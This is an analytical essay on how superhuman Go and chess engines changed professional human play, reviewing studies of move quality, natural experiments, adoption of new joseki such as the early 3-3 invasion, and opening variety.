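tuesdaybornwhale also draws a broader conclusion, that engines have had a minimal effect on human performance. He says that he makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game, and that the opening rarely gives either side a meaningful advantage. Human play has not measurably improved after move 60, where games between strong players are usually decided. In his view, players have copied patterns that they don't understand well enough to play better later on.

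Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so at the study's figure of 0.598 percentage points a move, a professional from after the change would gain about 18 percentage points of win rate over the same professional from before it. By a rough estimate, that is worth little more than one point of score, because an engine's win rate is very sensitive to the score when the game is close. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, White has a 60 per cent chance of winning from the empty board with a komi of 7.5 and 44 per cent with 6.5, a difference of 16 percentage points for one point of score.

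Professionals lose much more than that later in the game. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points according to KataGo. In games that were still close, professionals after 2016 made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but between moves 80 and 150 they made errors on roughly 5 to 10 per cent of their moves. Each player therefore made two or three errors in this stretch alone, and any one of them outweighs the gain from the opening.

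The gap between professionals and the engines is even larger. An interviewee in Lantz's *go lives* estimates that the engine FineArt wins about 90 per cent of its casual online games against professionals even after giving them two stones, which are worth 18 or 19 points. These games are fast, with a minute per move, and there are no comparable results from before 2016. Still, a one-point gain would close little of the gap.

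The objection is right about the size of the gain, but less convincing as evidence that players learned nothing they could use after move 60. The win-rate scale hides improvement once one side is well ahead. Cerioli and colleagues also found that fights are more closely linked than before 2016, so positions may have become harder. If so, a player who makes as many mistakes as before has improved. Researchers could settle the question by counting errors in positions of equal difficulty, but not by comparing average grades.

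Players can also become stronger without understanding more. A professional who has memorised better corner patterns and is a point ahead after 60 moves is slightly stronger than before, even without knowing why the patterns work. tuesdaybornwhale knows individual players who have clearly learned from engines. His stronger claim is about the typical professional, and the archive contains little evidence that typical professionals have gained anything deeper than good preparation.

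### Other explanations for the rise

Other things besides engines changed over the 71 years. The regression controls for the player and the move number, and a second version also controls for the month. Neither version controls for komi or the game's time limit.

According to Scientific American, the researchers started in 1950 because the modern rules date from that year. But komi kept changing. Beheim writes that it became standard in the early 1950s, then rose from 4.5 points to 5.5 and eventually 6.5. With a small komi, White had to play aggressively to make up for moving second, and Black could play cautiously. An engine that assumes a modern komi may rate both players' sensible moves too low. This could distort comparisons between distant decades, but it can hardly explain the break after 2016, because the measured quality of play stayed flat while komi was rising.

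Time limits are also an unlikely explanation, because they could produce the rise only if professionals suddenly had more time to think from 2017 on. Cerioli and colleagues used only tournaments with long time limits, often several hours per player, and still found a peak in tension between 2016 and 2019. Their finding supports the timing of the change, but it doesn't show that play improved.

The archive's size and make-up have changed over time. Beheim counts 6,134 games for 1946 to 1972, about 230 a year, and 31,559 for 2016 to 2024, about 3,500 a year. Leading Chinese players disappear from the archive in the 1960s, during the Cultural Revolution. Player baselines remove the effect of new people entering the archive, but they assume that each player's ability is otherwise constant. A teenager who turned professional in 2014 would probably have played better in 2019 even without engines.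 Teenagers in earlier generations also improved without producing a comparable rise, so such improvement could explain the recent rise only if the recent archive contained many more teenagers like these.

Individual professionals improved abruptly just as strong engines became available, which is hard to explain without the engines. But Shin and colleagues compared professionals only with their own past play and with earlier professionals. They had no comparison group that played in the same years without access to an engine.

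## Comparing players with and without access to engines

A comparison group helps to separate the effect of engines from other changes after 2016. If some players could study with engines and others could not, a change that affected everybody should show up in both groups, and only the difference between the groups is evidence of the engines' effect.

Researchers usually compare players with and without engines using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that players with engines at first lose an average of 3.5 percentage points of win rate per move compared with the engine's choice, and later lose 2.9. Over the same years, players without engines go from 3.6 to 3.4. The first group improved by 0.6 points and the second by 0.2, so the estimated effect of access is 0.4 points. The groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the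 same amount without engines. Researchers can check whether the groups changed in parallel before engines became available. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still not proven.

### Korean professionals in military service

South Korea requires men to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months. Professionals who were serving could not study with engines while their rivals could, and Shin and colleagues used this as a natural experiment in their 2020 paper. They had the results of 30,995 matches between 357 Korean professionals, and graded about 1.36 million moves played between January 2014 and March 2020. Not every match had a move record. At an average of 216 moves a game, the graded moves cover about 6,300 games, or roughly a fifth of the matches.

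The researchers averaged each player's gaps by month and looked at two events, AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. In the table, a negative number means the gap shrank more for players with access than for those without. The last column gives the range of true values that would fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
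|---|---|---|---|
| Between AlphaGo's win and Leela Zero's release | −0.076 | 0.133 | −0.34 to 0.18 |
| After Leela Zero's release | −0.278 | 0.094 | −0.46 to −0.09 |
| Placebo test | 0.081 | 0.090 | −0.10 to 0.26 |

After Leela Zero's release, players with access to engines gained an advantage of 0.278 percentage points per move over players without access, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage is modest compared with the average gap over all moves, which was about 3.5 percentage points. When players had only AlphaGo's games to study, the estimated advantage was close to zero.

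These estimates don't show that Leela Zero helped but AlphaGo's games did not. The estimate for the AlphaGo period is so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as 0.278. The two estimates differ by 0.202, and if they are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.163. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if access had mattered equally in both periods. If both estimates use the same baseline, some of their errors cancel and the comparison becomes more precise, but the difference would be convincing only if the estimates were strongly correlated.

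Besides losing access to engines, conscripts have less time to study, fewer strong training partners and fewer tournaments, so they might fall behind in any period. The placebo test addresses this by making the same kind of comparison where engines could not have made a difference. It found no disadvantage for the players without access, and it was precise enough that it would probably have detected an effect of 0.278.

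That is reassuring, but the comparison can't separate the effect of missing the engine from the effect of missing conversations with colleagues who were using it. Before 2016, professionals as a group were hardly improving, so a player who missed a year and a half of practice missed little. Once everyone else was learning quickly, a conscript missed both the engine and those conversations.

### Gains in the first 30 moves

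Choi and colleagues studied a wider population, 1,241 professionals from several countries who played 24,973 major games between 2015 and 2019. They used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of each game, 749,190 moves in total. They date the start of engine access to February 2017, eight months earlier than Shin and colleagues did, when an update gave Leela, Pascutto's older Go program, a neural network like AlphaGo's.

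Before the update, the average move lost 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards it lost 0.756 points less, an improvement of about 30 per cent. A version of the model that allows for trends implies that the gain grew from about 0.15 points in spring 2017 to 0.5 in early 2018 and 1.3 by the end of 2019.

Players also made fewer serious errors, which the researchers defined as moves that reduced the win rate by at least 10 points. The number fell by about a third, from roughly one per player every six games to one every nine. The largest single loss in the 30 moves shrank by 1.43 points, or 22 per cent.

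Choi and colleagues describe these two changes as the main ways in which players improved, but most of the gain must have come from small savings on moves that were never blunders, as one would expect if players simply knew better openings. Over 15 moves, a saving of 0.756 points a move adds up to about 11.3 points per game, and the player's worst move accounts for only 1.4 of those points, about an eighth.

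Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no group without access, because anyone could download the engine. They also had no data on how much each player used engines, so they compared groups that had probably used them to different degrees.

### Who gained most

Players under 27, the median age, improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points a move more than older players, depending on which other factors the model included. When the researchers divided the players into thirds by age, the youngest third improved by 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle third by 0.25 more. Before February 2017, the difference between the younger and older groups had been steady.

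The younger players also copied the engine more. The share of their moves that matched Leela Zero's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than it did among older players, while the share that matched any of its top five moves rose by only 1.8 points more. This suggests that they were learning the engine's top move in particular, not just gaining a better general sense of which moves were reasonable.

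In the university news release *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, Treacy (2025) reports that the researchers attribute the age difference to digital literacy. That is plausible, but the study did not measure digital literacy. Younger players may also have had more time to study, or fewer habits to unlearn.

Game results provide a check that doesn't depend on an engine's grades. Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. On the Elo scale, their lead grew from about 22 points to about 60. After adjusting for the players involved and their rankings, Choi and colleagues estimated the increase in win rate at 2.4 percentage points.

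Better play in the first 30 moves accounts for an estimated 19 per cent of this increase. Younger players may have gained the rest by also playing better later in the game. But many of them were teenagers or in their early twenties, an age at which professionals get stronger anyway, and some of their opponents were past their best. The results therefore support a change in the generations' relative strength but do not show how much of it came from engines.

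*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, compares players by country and treats Japan as the place with less exposure. AlphaGo played its famous matches in South Korea and China, and people in Japan searched for its name far less often. Players in the three countries had similar gaps before 2017. Afterwards, Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points a move more than Japanese players.

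Search figures are a weak stand-in for access, though, because they measure public curiosity rather than what professionals do at home. The researchers also assigned nationalities to players at random and found no effect, so the result for real nationalities is unlikely to be a fluke. Engines still may not have caused it, because national training systems differ in other ways, any of which could have changed in the same years.

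Players at every level improved. The best tenth reduced their gap by up to 44.8 per cent and the weakest fifth by a similar proportion, up to 49.3 per cent. Weaker players gained more in percentage points because their moves had lost more to begin with.

There is little evidence about women. Only men have to serve in the Korean military, so the group without access to engines in that comparison contains no women. Choi and colleagues collected the players' genders for the 2021 version, but compared players by age, country and skill. The same game records would allow a comparison of women and men.

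Choi and colleagues also compared pairs of opponents and found that moves improved most when two younger players met and least when two older players did. The researchers see this as further evidence of learning from engines, since a player whose opponent has also studied with one faces positions like those from training. The same pattern would also appear if both players had memorised the same sequences, because neither would force the other to leave them early.

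### Which part of the game improved

Shin and colleagues broke down the gap by stage of the game in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*. After AlphaGo's win, the gap hardly changed at any stage. After Leela Zero's release, it fell clearly for moves 1 to 50, but for moves 51 to 140 the curves from before and after the release coincide.

The 2021 breakdown counts each player's moves separately, so a player's fiftieth move comes at about move 100 of the game. The improvement therefore continues well past move 60, after which tuesdaybornwhale finds none. It also seems to conflict with the 2023 study of the game archive, which counted both players' moves together and found no gain for moves 51 to 60. This may be because the 2021 breakdown uses means and the 2023 study used medians. Professionals may have cut out some of their worst moves in the early middle game without playing better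 on most of the others.

Choi and colleagues found the same decline over the course of the game. Younger players improved by 0.203 points a move more than older players over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 over the first 180. The second average includes the opening, so the difference later in the game was smaller still. The younger players' extra gain was about 3 points over their own first 15 moves and 4.5 points over their first 90. That leaves about 1.5 points for the last 75 of those moves, or 0.02 a move, a tenth of the rate in the opening.

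Choi and colleagues suggest that the opening improved most because players are most uncertain at the start, when the board is nearly empty and they have the most moves to choose from, so an engine's advice helps most then. The 2021 version of their paper also mentioned repetition. A professional who plays 100 training games against an engine may see similar opening moves 100 times, but will meet any particular middle-game position only once. The published paper gives only the first explanation.

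The evidence fits better with the idea that players learned most from engines about positions that recur from game to game. The largest gains came in each player's first 15 moves, and moves 51 to 60 showed no improvement. If engines had helped most where players' own judgement was worst, the largest gains should have come between each player's moves 31 and 60, where, according to the study, the gap between players and engines was largest. Shin and colleagues suggest that the middle game is too complex and varies too much between games for players to learn much about it from an engine.

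Go professionals still have plenty to learn about the late game. In games that were still close, Cerioli and colleagues found that the share of moves losing more than three points of score approached 15 per cent between moves 170 and 190. They mention fatigue and time pressure as possible reasons, and studying with an engine would not fix either. But they measured errors only in games from 2016 onwards, so we can't tell from their figures whether professionals made more errors before then.

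If repetition is the explanation, that suggests imitation rather than transfer, because a player who has seen a position 100 times needs only to remember the answer. The improvement between about moves 60 and 100 is harder to explain by repetition because few whole positions recur by then, although a player may still recognise a local pattern.

### Eighteen months with only AlphaGo's games

Karlsson points out that the improvement came about 18 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when Leela Zero appeared. Shin and colleagues attribute the delay to players having to guess at the intentions behind AlphaGo's moves until Leela Zero let them observe an engine's reasoning.

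However, professionals also had far less material from AlphaGo than from Leela Zero. By October 2017, DeepMind had published only about 120 of AlphaGo's games, including its matches, fast online games and self-play games. For most of 2016, professionals had only a few games to study, including the five against Lee Sedol. With Leela Zero, they could produce as many games and analyses as they liked. Even if Leela Zero had shown only its chosen moves, they would have had far more examples to learn from.

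Players could also use engines to analyze their own games. AlphaGo's records covered positions that AlphaGo had reached, which might never come up in a professional's own play, but an engine at home could find the mistakes in a game the player had just lost. Shin Jin-seo said in a 2021 interview, quoted by Choi and colleagues, that this had made the traditional discussion of a finished game among players almost meaningless. Players now looked for the moves where the win rate had dropped, and knowing where they had gone wrong was useful even if they didn't learn why.

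Another possible explanation is that new ideas take time to absorb. Professionals may have needed a year or two to work through AlphaGo's moves, and would have improved in 2018 even if no open-source engine had appeared. The gradual rise that Choi and colleagues found is consistent with this. Leela Zero's release date is also a poor guide to when players gained access, because its network still needed months of training. The military comparison is evidence against delay as the whole explanation, because just as much time had passed for players without access, and they fell behind. But they probably also had less time to study AlphaGo's games.

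### What early chess computers suggest about practice

An older case from chess supports the idea that practice alone can help. Players in Western Europe could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players could not until 1989. The first model cost $200 (about $1,000 in today's money). In *Training with AI* (2023), which Choi and colleagues summarise, Gaessler and Piezunka followed about 20,000 players between 1970 and 2000 and used the difference in timing to estimate the computers' effect on their play.

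Players improved when they gained access, but only if they were weaker than the machines. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that the computer served as a training partner for people who had too few human ones. It was an imperfect substitute, partly because it didn't make human mistakes. The 12-year gap makes the difference in access clearer in this study than in any of the Go studies. However, Soviet and Western players differed in many other ways, and much besides access to computers changed in players' lives around 1989.

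These machines gave a single move and no win rates, alternatives or expected continuations. Players improved even though they could see only the engine's moves, as with AlphaGo. Unlike with AlphaGo, though, they could play against these machines themselves. This suggests that being able to play against an engine may matter more than seeing its calculations, at least for players who are short of practice.

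Choi and colleagues tried to rule out practice as the explanation in Go by checking whether professionals' moves improved after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program. They found no improvement. But Crazy Stone had an Elo rating just below 2,000, against about 3,800 for the best professionals. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 30,000 against them, so they had no reason to train with it. The chess study found no benefit from weaker machines either. The test shows that an engine has to be strong before professionals can learn from it, but not whether they then learn from its analysis or from extensive practice against it.

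### Whether win rates and variations are reasons

The two research teams describe the same tools differently. Shin and colleagues say that Leela Zero reveals its reasoning processes. Choi and colleagues write that AI only gives feedback on whether a choice was good or poor and does not yet explain why one choice is better.

If an engine gives one move a win rate of 54 per cent and another 51, a player who sees only those numbers knows which move to prefer in that position, but not what to do in a different one. The player can still use the win rates to identify which move needs explaining, and then look for the reason.

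A variation, the sequence of moves that an engine predicts will follow, can explain why a move is bad. For example, when a Go player asks about a natural-looking move, the engine may show a reply that captures five stones three moves later. This is a complete reason, and a human teacher would give the same one. The player can check it without trusting the engine and can look for the same capture in other positions.

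Opening moves seldom have such a clear refutation. The variation may end 15 moves later with nothing captured and a position that the engine rates 2 percentage points higher. To understand the original move, the player must then work out why that final position is better, which may be just as hard. Most of the measured improvement came in the opening, where variations often have this weakness.

An interactive tool helps because players can test an explanation by changing the position. If the engine stops recommending a move after a nearby stone is removed, that stone is probably part of the reason for the move. But a player could instead click through hundreds of variations and absorb typical shapes without forming any explanation. Either method would improve the player's moves, and the game records would look the same.

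Comparisons of players with and without access to engines therefore measure the effect of everything that came with an engine, including extra practice, feedback on one's own games and the variations. They may also understate that effect, because conscripts, older players and Japanese professionals could pick up engine moves from opponents who had studied with one, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

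To find out whether the displayed reasoning matters, researchers would need to vary it while keeping access to the engine the same. Two groups of professionals could query the same engine about the same number of positions, including some from their own games. One group would see only the engine's chosen move, while the other would also see win rates and variations. Both groups would then play new middle-game positions, to test whether what they learned transfers, and predict how the engine's choice changes when a stone is moved, to test whether they had found explanations that hold up.

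## Engine ideas that entered human play

Average improvement per move does not show which ideas professionals took from engines, but a few ideas are distinctive enough to trace individually, from the game in which they shocked commentators to ordinary tournament play. The most famous is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016.

### Move 37

Lee, who had White, had just placed a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge to claim territory there. AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit, a stone diagonally next to the opponent's and one line further from the edge, to press the opponent towards the edge. Shoulder hits were common against stones on the third line. The opponent gets a strip of territory along the edge, and the attacker gets a wall facing the centre. But Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so AlphaGo's went on the fifth, which offered Lee a wider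 strip than professionals thought Black should give away.

Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he assumed someone had transmitted the wrong move. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, he thought a more normal move would have supported some black stones nearby. Lee took almost 15 minutes to reply. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move.

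Hassabis calls the move decisive because of where the stone stood a hundred moves later. But a stone in the middle of the right side will probably be near some later fight, so its usefulness then doesn't show that it won the game. Lee did not describe a turning point, and says in the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) that he never felt he was leading.

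Later engines rate the move as good. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played the same move. Cerioli and colleagues plotted KataGo's win rate throughout the game and found the biggest jump in AlphaGo's favour at move 50. Lee, as White, played the even-numbered moves, so this points to a mistake by him.

If an engine has already found the best move, its estimate will hardly change when a player makes it, so the lack of a jump at move 37 is not evidence against the move. Checking whether move 37 gained anything requires comparing it with the alternatives. KataGo's main developer did this in a reply to the online question *what was so great about move 37*. He wrote that both players had other options that were about equally good, and that Lee's answer was fine.

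He also looked at what KataGo's policy network proposes before any search. A recent network gives move 37 a probability of about 25 per cent, 2,500 times the probability AlphaGo gave of a human playing it. He concludes that the move is hard for people because they must judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. It doesn't take deep search, since the possible continuations are fairly simple. Professionals in 2016 lacked that judgment for such positions.

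The person who asked the question offered up to $100 for an explanation that would teach a reader to look at several similar boards, pick out those where a move like this is a good idea, and say why. That is close to the standard for explanation used here, and KataGo's developer doubted that anyone could meet it. He thought that any verbal explanation would satisfy curiosity without helping anyone choose a move, and that professionals who now judge such positions better have mostly learned through practice and feedback.

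That makes move 37 a poor example of an idea people have come to understand, although they soon tried similar moves. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), which discusses the move as a side example in an argument about language, reports that professionals were experimenting with early fifth-line plays within months, but gives no counts. The exact position will hardly ever occur again, so a player who uses the idea has to choose a new place for it. Trying a fifth-line shoulder hit somewhere new is easy, though. Transfer would mean playing it only where it works, and the reports of experiments don't show that.

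*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) cites move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. Experts' surprise at the move supports this, but KataGo's developer places the move on a continuum with those that a top professional finds and a strong amateur would not consider.

### Why the early 3-3 invasion became acceptable

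The early invasion at the 3-3 point had a clearer effect on human play, and the reason for it is easier to explain. Many players open with a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from each edge. The opponent can then invade at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner. The invader takes the corner, and the defender builds a wall facing the rest of the board.

On a nearly empty board, such a wall can be useful in many directions, so professionals considered it worth far more than the small corner. Lin writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* (2017) that people would once have ridiculed an invasion under a lone 4-4 stone. Players normally approached the stone from outside and considered the invasion only when neither side offered a good approach.

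Baker and Hui (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, explain that AlphaGo played the invasion but omitted two exchanges near the edge, four stones in all, from the textbook sequence. Those exchanges settle the corner but also complete the defender's wall. Without them the corner is slightly less secure, but the opponent can't easily exploit this because the invader can either escape along the side or finish the sequence later. The invader gains territory and concedes only moderate influence over the rest of the board.

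The Go strategy blog resigning in sente (2021) explains how the omission affects the defender. The unfinished wall keeps a weak point that the old sequence would have repaired, and the invader has more ways to reduce the wall's influence from the side. A defender who continues in the old way gets a modest wall but loses the initiative, because the invader is free to play elsewhere. That continuation has largely disappeared from high-level openings. Defenders now choose mainly among three other replies, which the blog calls the double hane, the knight's move and the push.

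The old objection to the invasion was therefore sound for the old sequence, and Lin says that the traditional wall is still regarded as far superior to the corner. But the objection depended on exchanges that the invader didn't have to make.

This explanation can be tested in KataGo by giving the defender nearby stones that make the wall more useful. If the quality of the wall is what matters, the win rate should show the invasion becoming less attractive. The explanation is incomplete, though, because it shows why the new version improves on the old one but not why a player should invade rather than approach from outside. Engine play has also varied. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version* found that in a later version of Leela Zero, an approach move had replaced the 3-3 invasion as the most common pattern.

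The early 3-3 invasion spread in less than three years. Before AlphaGo, professionals had used it in one special setting. In the 2014 forum thread *Low Chinese*, a player asks why they had suddenly become fixated on invading at the 3-3 point against a particular opening formation. AlphaGo invaded early at the 3-3 point in only two of its 60 online games at the turn of 2017. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that those two invasions were shocking because professionals took it as common knowledge that the move was bad. In the 50 self-play games that DeepMind released in May 2017, AlphaGo played the early invasion about 40 times, including three times in one game.

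According to Baker and Hui, at least one professional had tried the new version in an official game by April 2017. Lin wrote in May that AlphaGo's ideas kept recurring in professional games and that players had refined some of them. A later column in the American Go E-Journal reports that Ke Jie had played the invasion in several games, as early as move 3, and that any professional tournament had many examples.

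*The Twenty Most Popular Current (2019) Joseki* (2019), the first broad count, covers professional games from January to 21 November 2019. The most common joseki was a basic 3-3 invasion, which occurred once every three games. Another version came second, occurring once every four games, and three more occurred once every 10, 11 and 19 games. If the categories don't overlap, the five versions add up to about five invasions in every six games. The figures are approximate, because players can reach the same position by different orders of moves and one game can contain the same pattern twice.

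Baker and Hui describe another corner idea that professionals adopted early. In a complicated family of sequences called the Magic Sword, AlphaGo often took territory and let the opponent build a powerful outside wall in return. It then approached the wall, which it could attack if the opponent didn't reinforce it. The Korean professional Kim Jiseok used this line in a tournament game and won.

AlphaGo's own games contradict the rule that territory is worth more than influence, though these examples might suggest it. In one game, White holds three corners while AlphaGo has little secure territory and relies on influence across the whole board. In another, AlphaGo plays six stones along the second line to keep two white groups apart, although a traditional Go saying associates such play with defeat. Baker and Hui conclude that the value of influence depends entirely on context, which is true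 but doesn't tell a player what to do next.

### Which corner patterns survived

The 3-3 invasion was part of a general replacement of standard patterns, which Choi and colleagues traced in *The dual edges of AI*. They obtained 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, with about 15 million moves by 1,714 players. They found 80,952 eight-move corner patterns in 52,507 of these games. They focused on the corner where fighting started first, because stones in one corner affect the sequences in the others.

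The researchers dropped any sequence in which one player left the corner before the eight moves were complete, so that the other played there twice in a row. AlphaGo's version of the 3-3 invasion gains by leaving a corner unfinished, so to the extent that professionals copied this, the study misses some of their most engine-like play.

The researchers found that the five patterns most popular before the Leela update of February 2017 quickly fell out of use after it. Professionals had rarely played four of the five patterns that became most popular afterwards. The most popular new pattern rose from practically zero to 18.7 per cent of all patterns.

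That pattern may well be a 3-3 invasion. The study found about three patterns for every two games, so 18.7 per cent of them would be roughly one every three or four games. In the 2019 list, the two most common invasions occurred once every three and once every four games. The similar frequencies suggest a match, but the two counts use different definitions of a pattern.

Choi and colleagues measured how fair each pattern was by how much the engine's win rate varied over the pattern's moves. The win rate varied less in the new patterns than in the old ones, which they take as evidence that professionals had acquired better knowledge. But players probably learned the new patterns from engines, so an engine's favorable evaluation of them is weak evidence of that.

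Choi and colleagues sort patterns by how their popularity changed rather than by who first played them, and the origin of many would be hard to establish. AlphaGo introduced the new Magic Sword line and the version of the 3-3 invasion that leaves out the exchanges. Professionals had already played the 3-3 invasion against one formation in 2014, and they refined AlphaGo's version after seeing it. When a professional tries a reply at home and keeps it because KataGo rates it highly, both the player and the engine have contributed.

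Engines also revived some moves that people had invented. The diagonal move named after Shusaku, a celebrated nineteenth-century Japanese player, was the sixth most common pattern in the 2019 list, appearing once every 17 games. One reader of the list was surprised to see it ahead of the usual alternative, and another replied that it was becoming popular again because engines tend to choose it.

The change in opening patterns probably matters less for results than its scale suggests. KataGo's developer says that in many of AlphaGo's 60 online wins, the human was in serious trouble by the end of the opening, according to engine evaluations, and he doubts this would happen as often today. But like tuesdaybornwhale, he considers the change in openings fairly unimportant for games between people. He thinks quick, consistent feedback on one's own mistakes probably helped more than any new strategic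 idea.

### AlphaZero's ideas in chess

Chess players already had superhuman engines when AlphaZero appeared, so its moves shocked them less, and they noticed its style more than any single move. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes their awe at its combination of aggression and patience, and a widespread feeling that it had grasped aspects of chess that others had overlooked.

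The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan tried to describe this style in *Game Changer*. The book arranges AlphaZero's games by theme, including outposts, piece activity, the march of the rook's pawn and colour complexes. An outpost is an advanced square from which no enemy pawn can drive a piece away. An active piece controls many useful squares. A colour complex is a set of squares of one colour that a player can no longer defend properly, often after losing the bishop that moves on that colour.

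AlphaZero often pushed its rook's pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board, several squares towards the enemy king. A pawn that gets close enough takes away one of the king's escape squares, possibly for the rest of the game. The threat of checkmate then ties down enemy pieces even without an immediate attack. AlphaZero also gave up pawns or pieces without a forced way of winning them back, in return for making its own pieces more active or restricting the opponent's for a long time. In both cases, a player gives up something they can count immediately, such as a pawn or several moves, for an advantage that may take twenty moves to matter.

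These explanations give the purpose of AlphaZero's moves in ordinary chess language, something Go players have never had for move 37. They are less useful for deciding when to make such a move, because players had long known about outposts, active pieces and attacks with the rook's pawn, and only the amount AlphaZero would give up for them was new. A grandmaster who has read that the rook's pawn is useful still has to judge whether pushing it is worth three moves in a given position.

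The themes also reflect the people who chose them. Schut and colleagues point out that people who study AlphaZero's games by hand interpret them using what they already know, which limits what they can find. They can easily overlook a plan that fits no existing heading, or file it under the nearest one. The familiar headings can still be accurate, and familiar words are easier to teach.

The evidence that grandmasters adopted these ideas is weaker than the evidence about Go corners. *Chess as a Testing Grounds* says that top players seem to push the rook's pawn more often since AlphaZero, but calls this anecdotal. Doknjas, in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, writes that neural engines have changed preparation, opening theory and middlegame ideas, most visibly among elite grandmasters, who get ideas by working with them. A grandmaster who pushes the rook's pawn today may therefore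 have got the idea from AlphaZero's published games, the book, or an engine's recent recommendation.

Counting rook-pawn advances before and after December 2017 could show the increase but would not distinguish between these sources. The count would also need a comparison with ideas that AlphaZero's games did not make prominent, since fashions in chess change anyway. Beheim cites research by Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) that found no clear disruption of human chess performance after Stockfish or AlphaZero. Young players in particular had improved markedly in the early 2000s, after Deep Blue, and players then kept improving steadily. AlphaZero's ideas may have spread without producing a visible jump in performance, because players already had engines that corrected most of their mistakes.

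### Did openings become more alike?

In Go, professionals moved closer to the engines' choices. *PGD* (2022), which presents a large dataset of professional games, found that the share of human moves matching an engine's choice rose steeply after 2016 in the first 50 moves, but much less later in the game. It attributes the difference to imitation being easier in the opening. *Hybrid social learning* describes a comparison in which researchers used an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero to replay human games from the last 300 years. Agreement with the engine had long been growing, then rose steeply from 2017.

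The early part of that trend shows that players can agree with engines without copying them. Players who died long before AlphaGo can't have learned from it, so people and engines must have found some of the same good moves separately. Beheim notes that this also happened in chess, where AlphaZero had no human games to learn from but came to prefer many of the same first moves as people, in roughly the same proportions.

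Whether openings also became less varied depends on how much of the opening one counts. Choi and colleagues found that corner play in Go became much less varied, even though whole games departed from earlier ones sooner. Beheim's measure, which covers only the first two moves, is the number of equally common openings that would be as varied as those actually played. Players have tried 256 combinations of first and second moves since 1600, but eight of them account for 90 per cent of games, and the measure for the whole collection is about 11.

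By this measure, variety fell from the mid-1980s to its lowest point in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when superhuman engines arrived. But in one large family of openings, where Black and White start on the 4-4 points of neighbouring corners, the number of common continuations up to move 7 shrank after 2016. Variety can therefore increase slightly in the first two moves while decreasing in the moves that follow.

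*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) draws on Beheim's results to argue that researchers should consider how players exchange information before attributing convergence to AI. Opening variety was highest in the early 1980s, when there were about half as many players as now and they formed many small groups. Variety fell as these groups merged into a few large ones. A good move can spread quickly through a large, connected community and displace the alternatives before anyone has developed them.

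This explains the early decline better than engines can, but it doesn't explain why the four most common corner patterns tripled their share after the first strong public engine appeared. Their share had been steady for about 15 years, while professionals were already exchanging games online. The engine probably led players to agree on which patterns were best, and the well-connected community spread that view quickly.

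Professionals have come to resemble engines only in some ways. Cerioli and colleagues compared games by the average distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. By these measures, professional games have moved closer to those of the strongest engines, mainly because they now contain more captures. But modern professionals also play slightly closer to the previous move, further from the edge and more often in contact with enemy stones than professionals did before 2016. A mixed group of tournament engines differs from human players in the opposite direction on all three.

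In chess, copying AlphaZero's first moves would make human play more varied. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* measured variety as entropy in bits, where b bits correspond to 2 to the power b equally likely moves. Before training, AlphaZero's policy network gave White's 20 possible first moves about equal probability, or 4.32 bits. Training reduced this to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven moves. Variety in recorded human games rose from 0.33 bits (little more than one move) between 1400 and 1800 to 1.87 bits (nearly four moves) in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is imperfect because the policy network's probabilities are not the frequencies with which AlphaZero played each move.

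However, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that online chess players who had received more engine feedback played less varied openings (a correlation of −0.59). Many of them seemed to specialise in the same openings. Feedback may have caused this, but people who have asked for a lot of it have usually also played many games, and experienced players may settle on the same few openings without an engine.

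### Why players can adopt a move without understanding it

Choi and colleagues interpret adoption as a sign of understanding. They found that the best tenth of professionals had adopted the new patterns more fully than the weakest tenth. The ten most popular patterns of 2021 made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns the top group played that year and 52.6 per cent of those the bottom group played. In 2003 the same ten had made up 4 per cent or less in both groups. The researchers argue that, because engines don't explain their choices, only highly skilled players can work out why a pattern is good and how to continue from it.

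This is plausible, because a memorised pattern is dangerous for a player who can't punish a departure from it. But the study did not test whether anyone understood the patterns. The best professionals may also copy more because they spend more time with engines, or because their opponents are better at exploiting a small disadvantage in the opening.

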